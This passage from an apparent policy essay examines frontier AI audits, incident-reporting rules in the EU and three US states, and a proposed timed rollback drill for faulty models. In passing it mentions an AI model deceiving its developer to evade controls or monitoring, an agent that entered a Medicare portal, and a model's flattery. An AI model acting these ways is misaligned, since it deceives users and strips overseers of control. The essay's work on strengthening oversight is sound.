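G42's framework provides for annual audits. A yearly check suits things that change slowly, such as who has the authority to withdraw a model. But a developer may change its models and traffic routing many times a year, so a rollback test from the last audit may not show how well a rollback would work today.

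Brundage and 47 co-authors (2026) propose audits that go much deeper. They define frontier AI auditing as rigorous outside verification of developers' safety and security claims, and evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors would have "deep, secure access to non-public information" and would examine the company's internal use of models, information security and safety decisions, as well as its public products.

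The proposal has four "AI Assurance Levels", with higher levels providing more confidence. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) describes Level 1 as some outside testing with limited access, much like the evaluations that AI companies already allow. That would not be enough to assess correction. An outsider who sends test requests can learn whether a fault has gone from a public app, but not when staff first saw it, who decided to act or whether the company's internal tools still run the faulty version. An auditor with deeper access could check claims such as OpenAI's survey answer that it can roll back models globally.

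### Which laws apply today

The most detailed rules on incidents are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice for complying with the EU's AI Act. The chapter covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The Act's duties for developers of these models took effect in August 2025, but the EU's AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The office sent developers its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

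Three American states have passed very similar laws. California's has been in force since January 2026 (*California SB 53* (2025)). New York's governor signed the final version of the state's law in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)). Illinois's law takes effect on the same day, but the audits it requires do not begin until 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026)).

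| Rules | In force in December 2026? | Deadline for reporting an incident | What the public will see |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Yes; the AI Office can enforce the underlying Act | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Summaries of frameworks and model reports, where necessary |
| California SB 53 | Yes | 15 days | Anonymised yearly summary of incidents, from 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | No, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | Anonymised yearly summary, from 2028 |
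| Illinois SB 315 | No, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | Redacted audit reports, from 2028; anonymised yearly summary, by January 2029 |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Their laws also exempt individual incident reports from public-records requests.

These laws have not yet required any state to publish a summary or any developer to publish an audit. The EU code does not provide for publishing incident reports. Organisations that grade companies will therefore get little from these laws before 2028, and the anonymised summaries won't help them compare developers.

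### What counts as an incident

The state laws require reports only of "critical safety incidents", and the definition is narrow. It covers four things:

- someone tampers with or steals a model's weights, and a person dies or is injured as a result;
- a model contributes to a catastrophe, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds;
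- a developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

On the published facts, probably none of the five corrections compared earlier would qualify. GPT-4o's flattery, the Claude bugs and Grok's sexualised images do not fit any of the four categories. Fable 5 caused no known injury. Even the OpenAI agent's entry into the Medicare portal would count only if the agent had deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes. A developer could therefore have a poor record of correcting its models without ever having to file a report with these states.

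The EU code covers more. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. It must report even if it has only a reasonable suspicion that its model was involved.

It can still be hard to tell whether the rules apply. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) questions whether the AI Act required OpenAI's report. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the attack on Hugging Face was reportable but that future incidents may not be. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of that attack from a company's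 blog post.

All these deadlines start when the company learns of the problem, so a developer that takes eight weeks to notice a breach and reports it the next day is on time. New York and Illinois do limit how long a company can investigate before it reports. Their 72 hours begin once the company knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so it can't wait for a complete account the way OpenAI did before telling Australia about the Medicare breach.

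To address slow detection, the EU code requires "appropriate" monitoring for as long as a model is on the market, but it sets no limit on how long a fault may go unnoticed. It suggests, but does not require, methods such as collecting users' feedback, paying for reports of faults, and watching public forums and known malware for signs of misuse. It does require developers to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards.

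### What a report would reveal about a correction

In a state incident report, the developer must give the date, the reason the incident qualifies and "a short and plain statement" describing it, but does not have to explain how it responded.

The EU code requires a developer's first incident report to include the incident's start and end dates, the harm, the chain of events behind it, the model involved and what the developer has done or plans to do. If the incident is unresolved, the developer must send an update at least every four weeks. A final report, due within 60 days of resolution, adds the root cause and any related patterns from monitoring, such as near misses. These reports would be excellent material for judging correction, but they don't have to include some of the most useful facts. Regulators would still have to ask when the developer noticed the fault, when it decided to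 act and when the correction reached each route to users.

The code is also firmer about withdrawal than most companies' frameworks. It says the developer "will" restrict, withdraw or recall a model "as necessary" if its risks are no longer acceptable, although the developer sets the criteria for acceptable risk. On 11 September 2026, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated the incidents at AI labs as the first test of how the EU would use its powers.

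The state laws could also improve the evidence that companies give voluntarily. All three forbid large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they are carrying out their frameworks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. If a company's framework promised a yearly rollback test, and the company skipped the test but claimed in the Future of Life Institute's survey to have done it, it might be breaking the law. The laws also require a company that materially changes its framework to publish its reasons within 30 days, which is close to the explained change logs that Stelling and colleagues asked for.

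### Illinois's audits

New York's bill originally required outside auditors too, but legislators removed that provision (MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). Illinois then became the first state to require them (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a developer must hire an independent auditor every year if it has annual revenue above $500 million and has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. The developer must give the auditor all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material departures and assess its internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge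 have real power. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

Such an audit will reveal more about correction if the company has made specific promises. The auditor checks compliance with one section of the law, which requires the company to follow its own framework. The framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. If the company promises to roll back a dangerous model within 12 hours and to test this every year, the auditor should ask for the test results. If the company says only that it "may" restrict a model, the auditor has almost nothing to check. Companies therefore have another reason to write a vague framework, since it would make the audit easier to pass.

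The deadlines for reporting incidents are in a different section, so the auditor does not have to check whether the company met them. The company also chooses and pays its auditor. The law bans financial ties between them and forbids payment that depends on the findings, but a company could still replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one the next year.

### Timing a rollback

An auditor could measure correction capacity more directly by watching a company roll back a model and timing it. The Future of Life Institute asks companies whether they have held a drill, and SaferAI gave NVIDIA a high mark for promising drills, but neither collects measurements.

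Suppose a developer adds a harmless fault to a new version of its model, so that the model answers a secret phrase with a specific nonsense word, and releases this version everywhere. On a day the emergency team does not know in advance, an auditor reports the phrase to the engineer on duty, and the team has to respond as if the fault were dangerous. The auditor then sends the phrase through every route to the model every few minutes to see which ones still return the nonsense word. The company's logs show how much traffic each route carries.

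The auditor reports the fault at 9:00, and at 9:50 the person in charge orders a rollback. The time to decide is 50 minutes. The results might look like this:

| Route | Share of traffic | Time from order to replacement | Traffic still on the faulty version afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own app | 50% | 40 minutes | 50% |
| API, customers using a general model name | 20% | 1.5 hours | 30% |
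| API, customers using a pinned version | 10% | 6 hours | 20% |
| Partner clouds | 15% | 11 hours | 5% |
| Internal tools | 5% | 28 hours | 0% |

The full rollback took 28 hours from the order and almost 29 from the auditor's report, though the company could truthfully announce that it had replaced the model for 95% of traffic within 12 hours. The slowest route was the company's internal tools, which an outsider testing the public app would not have seen.

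The auditor can combine these figures into an average exposure by multiplying each route's share of traffic by the time it took to replace the model there, then adding the results:

0.50 × 0.67 + 0.20 × 1.5 + 0.10 × 6 + 0.15 × 11 + 0.05 × 28 ≈ 4.3 hours

Adding the 50 minutes before the order brings the total to about 5.1 hours. If traffic is steady, the faulty version handled as many requests during the drill as the whole service would in 5.1 hours. The app carries half of the traffic but accounts for 8% of the exposure after the order, while the partner clouds and internal tools carry a fifth of the traffic and account for 71%. A company could improve its result more by working on those two than by making its app even faster.

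The average should not replace the time for the slowest route, because some routes are more dangerous than their traffic suggests. A few coding agents with access to a company's servers could do far more damage than a chatbot that a million people ask for recipes.

Finally, the auditor should check whether the fault comes back. On the third day after the rollback, for example, an automatic system might restart some servers from an old copy that still contains the faulty version. The auditor should therefore keep testing every route for at least a week, with enough requests to detect a fault that remains on only a few servers. Anthropic's routing bug initially affected 0.8% of requests. At that rate, an auditor would need to send about 375 requests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad answer, if every request that reached a faulty server showed the fault. If only one in a hundred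 of those requests showed it, the auditor would need to send about 37,500.

### What the drill leaves out

In this drill, the auditor tells the company about the fault, so the drill doesn't measure how quickly the company would have found it. This omission is large because detection took weeks for the first Claude bug and the Medicare breach, much longer than any rollback in the example. An auditor could test detection separately by planting a fault without telling the monitoring team. But auditors can plant only the faults they think of, and the most worrying faults may be ones nobody has imagined.

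The decision in a drill is also easier than in a real emergency. Nobody has to tell a major customer that its product will stop working, or explain to investors why the company has pulled its best model. The evidence is also clear, and nobody would argue over a planted nonsense word as Anthropic and officials did over the Fable 5 bypass. A quick decision in a drill shows that the right person was available and had the authority to act, but it is much weaker evidence that this person would act when doing so would hurt the business.

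An auditor could make the decision harder by supplying ambiguous evidence or including a false alarm the team should reject. Financial pressure would be more difficult to simulate realistically, so the best evidence of its effect will probably keep coming from real incidents.

A company could also prepare for the test. If auditors always used the same kind of fault, engineers might build a fast procedure for that fault alone. It would help to vary the fault and the date, and to ask the company to restrict a model in some drills and withdraw it in others. None of these drills would cover downloaded weights or stolen copies, and the auditor should say so in the results of any company that publishes its weights.

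### Security, cost and confidentiality

Companies have good reasons to be wary of giving outsiders access. Someone trying to steal a model could target an auditor's laptop, and a published table like the one above would show attackers which route stays open longest. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a taskforce report by Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (May 2026), addresses the problem of secure access. Illinois lets companies restrict auditors' note-taking, stop them from removing documents and require them to work on site.

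Auditing a rollback drill requires less access than most audits. The auditor needs to see the times of decisions, the list of routes and the share of traffic on each, but doesn't need to handle the model's weights. The company could publish the drill's total time and give the figures for each route only to regulators, at least until it had fixed the slow routes.

A more serious objection to frequent drills is that rolling back a model for every customer could break products that depend on the newer version, and the company would need enough spare computing power to run the older one. A drill on 1% of traffic would be safer, but it would not show whether the older version could handle all the traffic at once. Developers already release new versions and retire old ones regularly, so a cheap alternative is for an auditor to time how long one of these planned changes takes to reach each route.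 This would show whether the company knows where all its copies are, though it would not test the decision to roll back a model.

Fortune identifies the supply of auditors as a problem for the assurance levels in Brundage's proposal, and qualified people may be harder to find than money. This is a strong objection to expanding full audits quickly, because they require people who understand dangerous capabilities, security and corporate governance. It applies less to drills, since engineers who run large online services already know how to time a rollback.

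The hardest objection to answer is that companies will be more open with auditors and regulators if they do not expect their mistakes to be reported in the press or quoted in court. The EU code's statement that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing is meant to reassure them. Confidentiality may well lead to better corrections, but it gives customers and the organisations that publish safety indices no new evidence.

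As a compromise, Illinois lets companies redact trade secrets and sensitive security information from the published audit if they describe the kind of material removed and explain why. A company could use this to remove the one number that readers need. The state could prevent this for rollback drills by requiring every company to publish the few facts suggested earlier for the Future of Life Institute's survey, along with how long the decision took and whether the fault came back. An index could then compare companies directly.
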